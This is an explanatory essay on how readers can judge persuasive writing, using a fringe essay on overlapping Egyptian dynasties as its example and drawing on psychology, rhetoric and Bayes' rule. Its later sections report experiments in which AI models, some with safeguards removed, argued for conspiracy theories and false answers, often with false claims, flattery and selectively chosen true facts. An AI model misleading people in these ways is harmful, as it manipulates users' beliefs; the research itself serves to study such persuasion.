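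In a further experiment, some participants solved the anagram on its own and waited ten seconds before they saw the claim. Their aha moments made no detectable difference to their ratings. But the analysis included fewer than half of the 1,564 people recruited, and when the team looked only at correctly solved anagrams, the predicted difference between waiting and not waiting wasn't statistically significant. Participants also reported their aha moments after judging the claim, so believing it might have made them more likely to report one.

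An essayist can do something similar with a real puzzle. In the pharaoh essay, the writer might ask why two centuries of Egyptian history left so few royal tombs, let the reader wonder for a page, and then answer that those centuries never happened. Laukkonen gives an example from conversation in *New psychology research shows that aha moments can increase the perceived veracity* (Dolan, 2022), saying that colleagues had to trigger an aha moment before Laukkonen would consider their point of view.

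Knowing that false insights happen does little to prevent them. In *The illusion of insight* (2023), Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues used anagrams designed to lead people to a wrong answer that felt like a discovery. Simple warnings didn't reduce these false insights, and a detailed explanation of the trick reduced them only slightly. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* found that false insights tend to feel weaker than true ones, but a reader with only one insight has nothing to compare it with.

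Writing the puzzle down and listing other answers is safer than waiting for the feeling to fade. The ten-second delay came before people saw the claim, so it doesn't show that waiting undoes a belief they have already formed. Grave robbers, floods and bad luck could all explain missing tombs. If the writer leaves these out, the essay's own answer feels inevitable.

### The feeling that you understand

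The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks a sense of understanding can be even more dangerous than a flash of insight. Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need a rough way to tell when they have thought enough about a subject. They keep thinking while they feel confused and stop once the subject feels clear. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, so anyone who can produce that feeling in others can get them to stop looking before they find the flaws.

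Nguyen says a manipulator who wants to fake understanding has to imitate how it feels. When people come to understand something, scattered facts suddenly fit together. Once they understand it, they can sort new cases quickly, explain them and pass the explanation on. A system of ideas that offers all this will feel like knowledge. A manipulator has an advantage in building one, because he can leave out the awkward facts that an honest theorist has to include. The system doesn't have to be sound, as long as people stop inquiring before they find its flaws. Nguyen compares it to a Potemkin village, which needs only the fronts of houses if those persuade visitors not to go inside.

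Conspiracy theories are an example. A follower who believes that a hidden group controls the universities and newspapers can easily explain any professor's disagreement, and that ease makes the theory feel stronger. Nguyen quotes a flat-Earth believer who found life and the universe "now more manageable". Numbers can have the same effect without anybody intending it. The United Nations' Human Development Index reduces a country's quality of life to one score, which officials can rank and graph. The score is useful, but it's so easy to work with that people may not ask whether it measures what they care about.

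The argument rests on a hypothesis about how people decide to stop thinking, and Nguyen says the hypothesis needs more empirical work. The research on fluency supports part of it, since people do use ease as a clue to truth, but doesn't show that ease leads them to abandon important inquiries.

Nguyen advises treating clarity as "cognitive sugar". Just as many people have learned to be wary of food that tastes a little too good, readers can learn to investigate harder when an idea seems clear too easily. Clarity isn't a reason to reject an idea, though, because many true theories are very clear. Germ theory, for example, made sense of a great many diseases at once. Explaining the idea to a friend isn't much of a test either, because ease of explanation is part of what a manipulator imitates.

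It's more revealing to ask what the theory rules out. Suppose the pharaoh essay attributes most Egyptologists' silence to embarrassment. Would the author have attributed a hundred angry replies to embarrassment too? If so, the explanation would feel satisfying whatever the Egyptologists did, and their silence is no evidence for it.

### Stories and irrelevant science

Essays often open with a story, and a reader absorbed in it may be too busy following it to argue. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, call this absorption "transportation". They had people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. When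 asked to circle anything that seemed false, the more absorbed readers circled less.

Those results might just mean that people get absorbed in stories they already agree with. So in their last experiment Green and Brock reduced absorption by asking some readers to look for words too hard for a child of nine or ten. Those readers were less absorbed and afterwards held fewer beliefs that matched the story. Stories in general have a modest effect. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the research on narrative persuasion and found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading or hearing a story and holding the beliefs it favours.

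Readers can test a story's influence on them by replacing it with the statistic it stands for. "A psychiatric patient killed a girl in a mall" becomes "at least one psychiatric patient has killed someone", which nobody doubted and which is almost no evidence of how dangerous patients are in general. If the essay's case seems much weaker after the swap, the story persuaded them more than the evidence justified.

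Technical detail can impress readers for equally poor reasons. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations also included an irrelevant mention of brain scans or a brain region. Even people with no training could tell good explanations from bad ones when the neuroscience was left out, but they found the bad ones much more satisfying when it was included. It had the same effect on students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, but not on experts.

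The effect has held up better than the one for colours. The added neuroscience had made the explanations longer, so Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) varied length and neuroscience separately, and found that each made explanations more satisfying. Michael and colleagues (2013) concluded, however, that a brain image has little or no influence on how credible an article seems. They ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people to follow up an earlier report that such images make articles more credible.

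The pharaoh essay might similarly explain how carbon-14 decays, though its argument uses no carbon dates. Readers who don't know the subject can still delete the technical passage and see whether any later step depends on it.

### Devices of the essay form

An essay can also persuade through presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted without asserting them. "Why did Egyptologists ignore the overlap for so long?" presupposes that there was an overlap and that Egyptologists ignored it, and a reader who starts thinking about their motives has accepted both. Loftus and Zanni (1975) showed people a film of a car accident, then asked some whether they had seen "the" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "a" broken headlight. People asked about "the" headlight were more likely to say yes, even when the film showed none. *Illusory implications* (2025) reports that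 incidental exposure to an idea can be enough to induce beliefs. A reader can find presuppositions in an essay by taking each of its questions and listing the statements that must be true for the question to make sense.

A writer can add a judgment to a fact by choosing a loaded synonym. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed people films of car crashes, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. The estimates averaged 34 miles per hour for "hit" and about 41 for "smashed into". Similarly, an essayist who writes that scholars "clung to" a date reports the same event as one who writes that they "kept" it, but adds a criticism. Readers can replace each charged word with the most neutral one that fits the facts, then check whether they still feel that anyone did something wrong.

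An essay can also move in small steps from a claim nobody disputes to one hardly anybody believes. If an argument has eight steps, each 90% likely to be right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Yet no single step is worth objecting to. The wording may drift as well, so that dynasties that "may have overlapped" on the second page "overlapped" by the fifth. Reading backwards from the conclusion makes the drift easier to see.

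Confessing a weakness makes a writer look honest. In *How to persuade me*, a blogger lists things that make an argument more convincing to them "regardless of how true it is". They like people to volunteer a plan's drawbacks at the start, and like it even more when someone admits that a drawback looks unacceptable but defends the plan anyway. They also enjoy hearing that X is just a form of Y, provided the claim isn't ridiculous. This is only one person's account, but many readers will recognize themselves in it. A useful confession changes something later in the essay. If the author admits that an inscription is damaged but then relies on every word of it, the admission has changed only the reader's opinion of the author.

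*The most persuasive writing neutrally surveys both sides of an argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that writers go further and present both sides, because this is more convincing and more accurate. For example, its writer found everything sound in a popular post warning the effective altruism movement against spending too much on "meta-charity" (work that supports or promotes other charities), but hardly changed their mind, because that post left out strong considerations on the other side and never measured how much the movement was spending. They would rather see the best arguments each way, followed by a judgment about which deserve the most weight.

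The writer accepts that a survey is duller and takes at least twice as much work, but thinks the benefits outweigh this. Readers mostly objected to the claim in the title. In an update, the writer stood by the claim, at least for themselves, and added that if one-sided posts do persuade better, that is more reason not to write them.

O'Keefe (1999), which combined experiments comparing one-sided messages with ones that mentioned opposing arguments, gives the readers some support. Messages that raised and refuted objections were more persuasive than one-sided ones. Outside advertising, messages that raised objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones. So an essay that looks like a neutral survey but refutes every objection it raises may well be the most persuasive form for most readers, while a truly neutral survey probably isn't. Readers can check for this by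 asking whether a competent Egyptologist would recognize the objections as their own, and whether the essay leaves any of them unrefuted.

A rhetorical device may still work on you after you spot it. David MacIver, who admitted in *Warning* to using "we" as a rhetorical trick, said in a later post that telling readers how a trick is done doesn't stop it working.

### When readers notice a weak argument

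Readers do still respond to the quality of arguments under the right conditions, some of which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo worked out. In an experiment with Rachel Goldman (1981), they had students listen to a case for making all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some students heard strong arguments and others weak ones. Some heard that the case came from a commission led by a Princeton professor, others that it came from a high school class. The quality of the arguments made the main difference to the students' opinions if the exam might start the following year, but the source mattered more if the exam was ten years off.

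Petty and Cacioppo concluded that people weigh arguments when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so, and otherwise rely on cues such as expertise. Many Labs 3 (2016), a large replication project, found that strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but did not reproduce Cacioppo and Petty's finding that the gap was wider among people who enjoy thinking. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) did find a wider gap, using materials they considered better. Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by checking which ones gave other students favourable thoughts, so the results show that attentive people are moved by arguments that other attentive people find convincing, which are not necessarily good arguments.

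Problems with a definite right answer avoid this difficulty. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked people to solve short logical problems and give their reasons. Later they showed participants one of their own arguments as if it were somebody else's. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when it was wrong. Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers, takes results like this as evidence that people are lazy about their own reasons and fairly demanding about other people's.

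Readers of the pharaoh essay will find this kind of scrutiny hard because they have little at stake and know little about Egypt. Once convinced, they may also treat the author's reasons as their own. They can scrutinize the argument better by writing it out in plain words and examining it as if it came from a stranger.

### Rewriting a paragraph as premises

Here is how the essay might put its central point:

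> Every visitor to the royal cemeteries ends up asking where the tombs are, and no guide can answer. We are told that a line of kings filled these two centuries, yet they left barely a handful of burials. For decades scholars have propped up their phantom centuries with one excuse after another. Meanwhile, they prefer not to discuss an inscription in a small temple that names a king from each dynasty side by side. I admit the stone is damaged. But once you see that the dynasties ruled together, the mystery vanishes, because the missing tombs belong to years that never happened.

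Written as bare premises, with the unstated ones added, the argument is:

1. Archaeologists have found few royal tombs from two centuries of the textbook chronology.
2. A damaged inscription names one king from each dynasty.
3. Kings named together in an inscription reigned at the same time. (Unstated.)
4. If one king from each dynasty reigned at the same time, the dynasties overlapped by two centuries. (Unstated.)
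5. Therefore the dynasties overlapped by two centuries.

The rewritten version leaves out the puzzled visitors and the pleasure of finding out what the guides couldn't tell them. It also drops "phantom", which assumed the conclusion, and "excuse", which condemned explanations that the original paragraph never describes. It omits the claim that scholars were reluctant to discuss the inscription, which was about their motives and had no evidence. The admission about the stone remains in the word "damaged", which now counts against the argument.

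The two unstated premises are weak. A scribe might name a dead king beside a living one, and even if these two kings reigned together, they might have done so for only a year.

The tombs are a worse problem. Putting two dynasties side by side shortens the calendar but leaves the same number of kings, each of whom presumably needed a tomb, so the overlap doesn't explain why archaeologists have found so few. It would help explain a shortage of ordinary graves, since fewer people die in fewer years. The paragraph is most satisfying when it seems to solve the mystery, but its explanation doesn't work, and a reader can discover this without knowing any Egyptology.

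A rewrite can be unfair too, because a hostile reader can easily leave out the premise that made the argument work. The rewrite should be one the author would accept, with any qualifications left in. If the argument still seems convincing in that form, the reader has a short list of claims to check, starting in this case with what the inscription says and what the scribes usually did.

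## Whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones

If true conclusions were much easier to argue for than false ones, readers could spend less time checking an essay's claims. Someone convinced by the pharaoh essay could then treat being convinced as evidence that the dynasties probably did overlap. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how often essays with true conclusions convince their readers, compared with essays with false ones.

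### Plato and Aristotle

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates questions a celebrated teacher of rhetoric about what rhetoric does. They agree that knowing something is different from believing it, because only a belief can be false, and that persuasion can produce either. But a speaker in a law court doesn't have enough time to teach a large crowd about right and wrong, so Socrates concludes that rhetoric produces belief without instruction.

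He then draws an awkward consequence from Gorgias's claim that an orator can be more convincing than a doctor about health. Gorgias meant more convincing to a crowd, and most people in a crowd don't know medicine. So a speaker who knows nothing about a subject needs only some device for persuasion to convince ignorant listeners better than an expert would. Both agree that the orator won't be more convincing than the doctor to people who know medicine.

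Aristotle is more hopeful in *Rhetoric*, where he writes that what is true is "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He thinks people have a good enough natural instinct for truth and usually arrive at it, so when judges decide wrongly, he blames the speakers. He still wants students to practise arguing both sides of a question, because that helps them see the facts and answer an unfair opponent.

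Aristotle qualifies this a good deal. Some audiences can't be instructed, so even a speaker with exact knowledge won't convince them. Speakers can also stir up anger or pity, which he compares to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he thinks a speaker's apparent good character may be the most effective means of persuasion. He expects more of these tricks in court than in a political assembly. Citizens in an assembly decide matters vital to their own interests and watch for irrelevance, while jurors decide other people's affairs and tend to give in to whichever speaker pleases them. Like those jurors, the reader of the pharaoh essay has little at stake.

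Plato and Aristotle are closer than they look. Neither thinks an ignorant speaker will do well with listeners who know the subject and care about the answer. They disagree about listeners who don't know the subject or don't care about the answer.

### Paul Graham on sounding good and being right

The programmer and investor Paul Graham (2009), in *Persuade xor Discover*, argues that trying to persuade readers makes a writer worse at finding things out. ("Xor" means "one or the other, but not both".) He gives two versions of a paragraph from one of his essays, on labour unions. The first mocks people who credit the early unions to heroic organizers, because they can explain why unions are shrinking now only by supposing that workers have lost their courage. The second praises the early organizers, says that today's leaders would be just as brave, and concludes that the decline must have another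 cause.

Both versions make the same point, and Graham believes everything in the second. He still prefers the first. The courage of union leaders is beside the point, he says, and he would have added the praise only to get the idea past readers who like unions. A writer who does this often starts to mix up the padding with the idea. Graham also fears that he would begin to shy away, without noticing, from ideas that would be hard to sell. The most surprising conclusions differ most from what readers already think, so they need the most selling, and the writer has less effort left for working out whether they are true. (He admits to one piece of pandering, which is switching to "you" because it flatters readers and costs no extra words.)

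Sixteen years later, Graham (2025) argued in *Good Writing* that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right, which seems like the opposite view. When he rewrites an awkward sentence, he would never accept a less true version, so any change to the ideas is an improvement. He compares this to shaking a bin of objects, which settle more tightly even though the shakes are arbitrary. Smooth prose is also easier to reread, and he rereads some passages 50 or 100 times to look for anything that seems wrong. He also thinks a train of thought has a natural rhythm, so a sentence that sounds wrong often contains a muddled idea.

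The two essays are compatible, because pleasing a reader's ear is different from pleasing their opinions. Graham also limits the later claim to writing that develops ideas, which excludes textbooks and reports on experiments, where the ideas come from elsewhere. He accepts that a beautiful essay can be false, but says a liar has to begin by almost believing it, and then reason well from a false premise. For instance, if the number of jobs in a country were fixed, immigrants really would be taking them from other people. So good writing is a sign of internal consistency, which leads to truth only if the writer is honest. He thinks it safer to reason from bad writing, since clumsy prose usually means that the ideas are wrong too.

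Graham's evidence comes from revising his own essays, so it compares drafts by one honest writer, whereas a reader has to compare different writers. Polishing might improve every essay Graham writes, but a practised crank could still write better than a scrupulous beginner. An honest writer can also be wrong, by reasoning consistently from a mistake. Graham excludes writing that reports ideas developed in some other way, and this exception makes prose a bad guide in the case of the pharaohs. The Egyptologists' ideas come from excavations and inscriptions, so their reports can be badly written and still be right, while the blogger's essay may be a pleasure to read because most of the blogger's work went into the writing.

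### Methods that favour whoever is right

An asymmetric method of persuasion works better for someone who is right than for someone who is wrong. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander says he thinks logical debate is asymmetric, because logic done properly can only prove true things. Violence is symmetric, since bad people can punch as hard as good ones. Documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film somebody who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. Whoever has the better film-makers will win, whether or not they are right. Alexander would still use symmetric methods, because the other side will, but he expects them to win only about half the time in the long run.

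Debate favors true claims only under demanding conditions. Alexander wants two people who have chosen to talk, respect each other, stick to the subject, have no audience to impress, and accept that they might be wrong. An article written to convince its author's opponents doesn't meet these conditions. By his standards, a persuasive essay is mostly a symmetric method, meaning one that works as well for false claims as for true ones, even if it contains a lot of logic.

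Alexander does suggest a kind of article that would come closer. After two journalists quarrelled in print over gun statistics, he wondered what would have happened if they had written one article together and included only what both approved. Two teams of researchers did something similar after reaching opposite results on whether fact-checking makes people cling to false beliefs. They designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and found that fact-checking generally doesn't have this effect. A reader has far more reason to trust a joint article on the pharaohs by the blogger and an Egyptologist than an essay by either alone.

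Alexander's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) suggests that argument may sometimes favour the wrong side. If the arguments that are easy to follow mostly point one way and the hard ones the other, people who study the question will move away from the truth before they move back. He describes his own changes of mind about minimum wages this way. At 15 he thought they obviously helped the poor, at 20 introductory economics convinced him that they destroyed jobs, and at 25 a few studies suggested that they didn't. By 30 he was hopelessly confused, because he knew of one analysis of 64 studies that found no harm and a review of more than 100 that found a lot.

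He also thinks American politicians should earn much more. Raising the pay of every member of Congress and cabinet secretary to $1 million would cost about $2 per taxpayer, and would repay that many times over if it led to slightly better decisions about trillions of dollars. But he expects that he would lose a public argument about it, because his case takes a paragraph to explain and an opponent only has to mention poor single mothers. A reader who disagrees with him about pay can still accept that short arguments have an advantage over long ones.

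The pharaoh essay benefits in the same way. Anyone can see why an inscription that names two kings together suggests they reigned together. The reply depends on what temple scribes usually did, which takes years to learn and is dull to explain. So a reader who spends an hour on the question may end up more wrong than one who never thought about it.

### Four devices and a test

Most essays mix logic with other persuasive devices, so a reader has to look at each device separately and ask whether it would help the writer just as much if the point were invalid. If it would, it gives the reader no reason to believe the point.

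Clear structure tends to help true claims more than false ones. When a writer lays out the premises and shows how the conclusion follows, readers can more easily see any gaps in the argument. The pharaoh essay's argument, for example, didn't explain the missing tombs at all once it was reduced to its premises. But headings and numbered points can make an essay look organized without showing how one claim supports another, and they help false claims as much as true ones.

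A vivid example doesn't always favor the true claim. Suppose a blogger argues that kings named together in an inscription must have reigned together, and an Egyptologist describes an inscription that names a living king beside one who had been dead for a century. That example is direct evidence against the blogger's claim, and the blogger can't produce a real one that proves the opposite. But the blogger could give an exciting account of finding an inscription whether or not the claim was true, so the account doesn't support it.

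Tone barely helps a reader tell true claims from false ones, because anyone can sound calm, modest or confident. It becomes slightly informative when a writer is sure about some claims and doubtful about others, because this shows the reader which claims to check, and the writer loses credibility if the confident ones turn out to be wrong.

Citations help distinguish true claims from false ones only if somebody checks them. A page number makes it easier for a critic to catch a writer who has misreported a source, so giving one is riskier for a writer who is wrong. A reader who never looks anything up, and doesn't know whether anyone else has, can tell little from a long list of references except that the writer seems learned.

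### AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

It is hard to test persuasion fairly with human writers, because the people who argue for a false view differ from those who argue against it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the same AI argue both sides. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The average rating in the first experiment was about 55. Participants then discussed the theory with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated it again. In the first three experiments, an AI fact-checker judged 91% of the theories false.

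The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the AI's claims that the fact-checker rated false when the AI argued for a theory.

| AI and instructions | Rise after arguing for the theory | Fall after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
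| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI was free to lie, neither arguing for a conspiracy theory nor arguing against one was consistently more persuasive. The case against a theory produced more big changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard it moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. But in the first two experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial when it promoted a conspiracy theory, so readers who judged an argument by how good it seemed would have done worse than chance.

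Telling the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its success at promoting the theories by roughly two-thirds and left its success at debunking them about the same. Part of the drop came from the AI failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, often because it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's.

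The AI still had some effect, and most of what it told people was true. An AI that can't invent evidence can still pick the suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. In the first two experiments, even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the rest. This is the manipulation by sound argument that Breakey describes, and an essay that uses it can pass a line-by-line fact-check.

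A fourth model in the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points. Truth's large advantage here came from how OpenAI had built the model rather than from the listeners. A human author defending a false belief has no such restriction.

In a second conversation after the first experiment, an AI told people in the pro-conspiracy group that they had been misled, and it rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This offers essay readers only limited comfort, because the correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims participants had just heard. Few people who read a misleading essay get such a correction unless they look for a critic.

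Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the last experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it, though nobody actually posted anything. After the AI had argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok had argued for a theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by less than 9 points, which could have been chance, and Gemini had no detectable effect. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, perhaps because being publicly wrong is embarrassing. A reader can therefore imagine defending the new dates of the pharaohs to an Egyptologist, and notice how confident they still are.

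### Advisers with a true or a false answer to defend

Everyone in those experiments started out undecided, so the results don't show whether people who know something about a subject are harder to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied both groups. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. Participants got about half right.

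Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The first three experiments used 671 American undergraduates as participants and GPT-4.5 as the adviser. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

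In the first experiment, each participant's fifth question was one they felt very unsure about. The AI talked people into false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76% of the time, a difference well within the range of chance. The second experiment also found no advantage for true answers on the fifth question. In the fourth experiment, participants were about 90% confident in their original answer, and advisers did better when arguing for true answers. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance.

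Jones and colleagues then combined the AI conversations from all four experiments, keeping only those where the adviser's record couldn't have affected the comparison. True claims had an advantage of about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident, and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of this came from people who had been right to begin with. The AI could talk them out of a correct answer 82% of the time when they were 50% confident, but only 60% of the time when they were 90% confident. People who had been wrong gave way about as often whether they were confident or not. So true claims did better mainly because people who knew the answer resisted false arguments, not because the true arguments were much more powerful.

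Confidence isn't a reliable sign of being right, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable in a field didn't resist persuasion better than others, but people who enjoy thinking hard did resist a little better.

Conversation also seems to matter. In the third experiment, some participants only got a message giving the supposed correct answer, with no discussion. In the early rounds, without feedback on their answers, participants accepted true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time after a conversation. With only the message, they accepted 25% and 32%. Talking an answer through may expose its contradictions. But a message with no reasons is very different from an essay, so this doesn't show that true claims have no advantage in written arguments.

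Across all the questions, the AI abandoned 8% of the false answers it had to defend, but only one of 1,467 true ones. Some false answers were especially hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its tenth-day size. The answer is the ninth day, and when the AI had to argue for the fifth, it gave up 54% of the time. These results fit Aristotle's view that true claims are easier to argue for. They are less encouraging for someone reading about ancient Egypt, because a claim that two dynasties overlapped contradicts nothing that most readers know.

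The human advisers did worst when they defended a false answer they had originally rejected. When they argued against their original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the new answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, and that difference could be due to chance. This fits Graham's remark that a liar has to begin by almost believing the lie. A writer who sincerely believes a false claim may therefore be more dangerous to a reader than one who is lying.

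In the conversations, the AI used mathematics and general scientific principles more often when it was defending a true answer, but neither detectably predicted success. Flattery and misleading statements did. These are only correlations, and the AI may have flattered people who were already starting to agree. But an AI that opened with flattery was more likely to succeed even after the researchers accounted for how much the participant had disagreed in their first message.

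Participants were poor at learning whom to trust unless they were told the right answers. In the third experiment, those who heard the right answer after each conversation went along with an always-right AI 67% of the time on the last question, and with an always-wrong one 21% of the time. For those who never heard the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, which isn't a significant difference. They had often rejected the always-wrong AI's claims in the early rounds, but they didn't trust it any less afterwards. Readers apparently have to make a deliberate effort to follow Yglesias's advice to stop listening to people who get easy things wrong.

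### What the advantage depends on

The two sets of experiments are consistent, since Costello's participants were undecided and Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for truth among people who were half sure. In their combined estimates, the AI persuades someone who starts out 50% confident about 83% of the time with a true answer and 82% with a false one, so being persuaded is almost no evidence that the answer is true. For someone who starts out 90% confident, the figures are 77% and 60%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3:1. The ratio for human advisers was higher, at 65:33 or about 2:1, but that includes advisers defending answers they didn't believe. Among those who argued for their own answer, as essayists usually do, it was again about 1.3:1.

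These figures come from short conversations about puzzles, and might be higher or lower for long essays. An essay's writer has more room to give evidence, and its reader has more time to look for mistakes but can't interrupt. The writer also chooses the subject, and may pick one where the false answer is easy to defend.

True claims can be easier to argue for because some persuaders can't or won't argue well for something false, as with GPT-5.2 and the advisers who had to defend answers they had rejected. They can also have an advantage because some listeners know enough to resist false claims. The reader of the pharaoh essay can't count on the author's scruples, because the author probably believes every word, and the reader doesn't know enough about Egypt to resist. But the reader can use an expert's knowledge by finding a public exchange between the author and an Egyptologist. In that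 exchange, the author may have successfully defended the claim that two dynasties overlapped by two centuries, or retreated to claiming only that two kings may once have met.

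## Working out how much a convincing argument should move you

A reader may find no such exchange, or may read one and still be unable to tell who won. Scott Alexander writes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that he couldn't tell whether Velikovsky or his critics were right, and that reading other cranks, rather than the mainstream case, finally resolved his confusion. Some wrote nearly as well as Velikovsky, all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, and their theories contradicted one another. They variously claimed that Noah's Flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization, or giant waves from a meteor strike.

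At least three of those four theories had to be false, yet each had seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to believe the archaeology professors. If somebody insists on telling him that the Early Bronze Age was nothing like what historians think, he will agree that the argument makes sense but not change his mind.

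Scott Alexander uses "epistemic learned helplessness" to mean refusing to be moved by arguments in a field where you can't tell good ones from bad. He adds that Bayes' rule supports this policy. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior.

Alexander wrote the essay after a friend complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, because they reject a valid argument's conclusion when they dislike it. Alexander thinks most people are right to reject whatever sounds weird, since a smooth politician or salesman could otherwise talk them into anything. For a similar reason, he approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies. He had heard that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong, so doctors do better to wait until other researchers have repeated and reviewed them.

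He concedes that the policy has costs. In some circles the weird-sounding belief is that astrology doesn't work, so a rule against weird beliefs protects whatever the people around you already think. And only people who don't follow the policy can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, and make enough noise about it for others to consider it. (He thinks they are also more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists. He suggests that many terrorists are engineers partly because a clever engineer has never had a bad experience with an argument beyond their skill, but he offers no evidence for this.)

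### Turning conviction into a probability

Bayes' rule turns Alexander's remark into a calculation. Because the reader can't assess the temple inscription, the evidence here is the fact that the essay convinced them. Suppose that before opening the pharaoh essay, the reader gave a 5% chance (odds of 1:19) to the claim that the textbook dates are wrong by two centuries. If essays like this one convince the reader 60% of the time whether their claims are true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the probability stays at 5%.

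Now suppose that such essays convince the reader 90% of the time when their claims are true and 60% of the time when they are false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5:1, so the posterior odds are 1.5:19, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 5% to about 7.3%. Counting essays gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such essays, 50 make true claims, and 45 of those convince the reader. The other 950 make false claims, and 570 of those convince the reader. So 45 of the 615 convincing essays, or about 7.3%, make true claims.

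The table gives the result for other rates, and for a reader who started out undecided.

| Convinced if true | Convinced if false | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1:1 | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5:1 | 7.3% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 3:1 | 14% | 75% |
| 90% | 5% | 18:1 | 49% | 95% |

A reader should move from 5% to roughly even odds only if false essays convince them just one time in 20. Few people are that hard to fool about a subject they don't know.

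The prior has to be the probability the reader gave the claim before reading the essay. Someone who is already convinced will probably remember having been more open to the idea than they were, so it's safer to ask what they would have thought if they had seen the claim only as a headline. A reader who stays at 5% still thinks the claim has one chance in 20 of being true. Alexander goes further and writes that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right.

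Experiments give some idea of the real rates. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. On each question, a persuader pushed them towards either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The persuader was either another person, who earned money for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older AI model. When the persuader was human, quiz takers gave the answer they were pushed towards 85% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of 2.4:1. For Claude, the figures were 89% and 46%, or 1.9:1. Those ratios would raise a 5% prior to about 11% and 9% respectively.

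These figures overstate how much being convinced should move you, though, because they count a truthful persuader as successful even when the quiz taker ignored the persuader and already knew the answer. Suppose quiz takers would get 60% of the answers right alone, and all of them ignored the persuaders. Persuaders arguing for right answers would still seem to succeed 60% of the time, and those arguing for wrong answers 40% of the time. That 1.5:1 ratio would come entirely from what the quiz takers already knew. A reader who used it would count their own knowledge twice, since it is already in their prior.

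### Whether clever arguers provide any evidence

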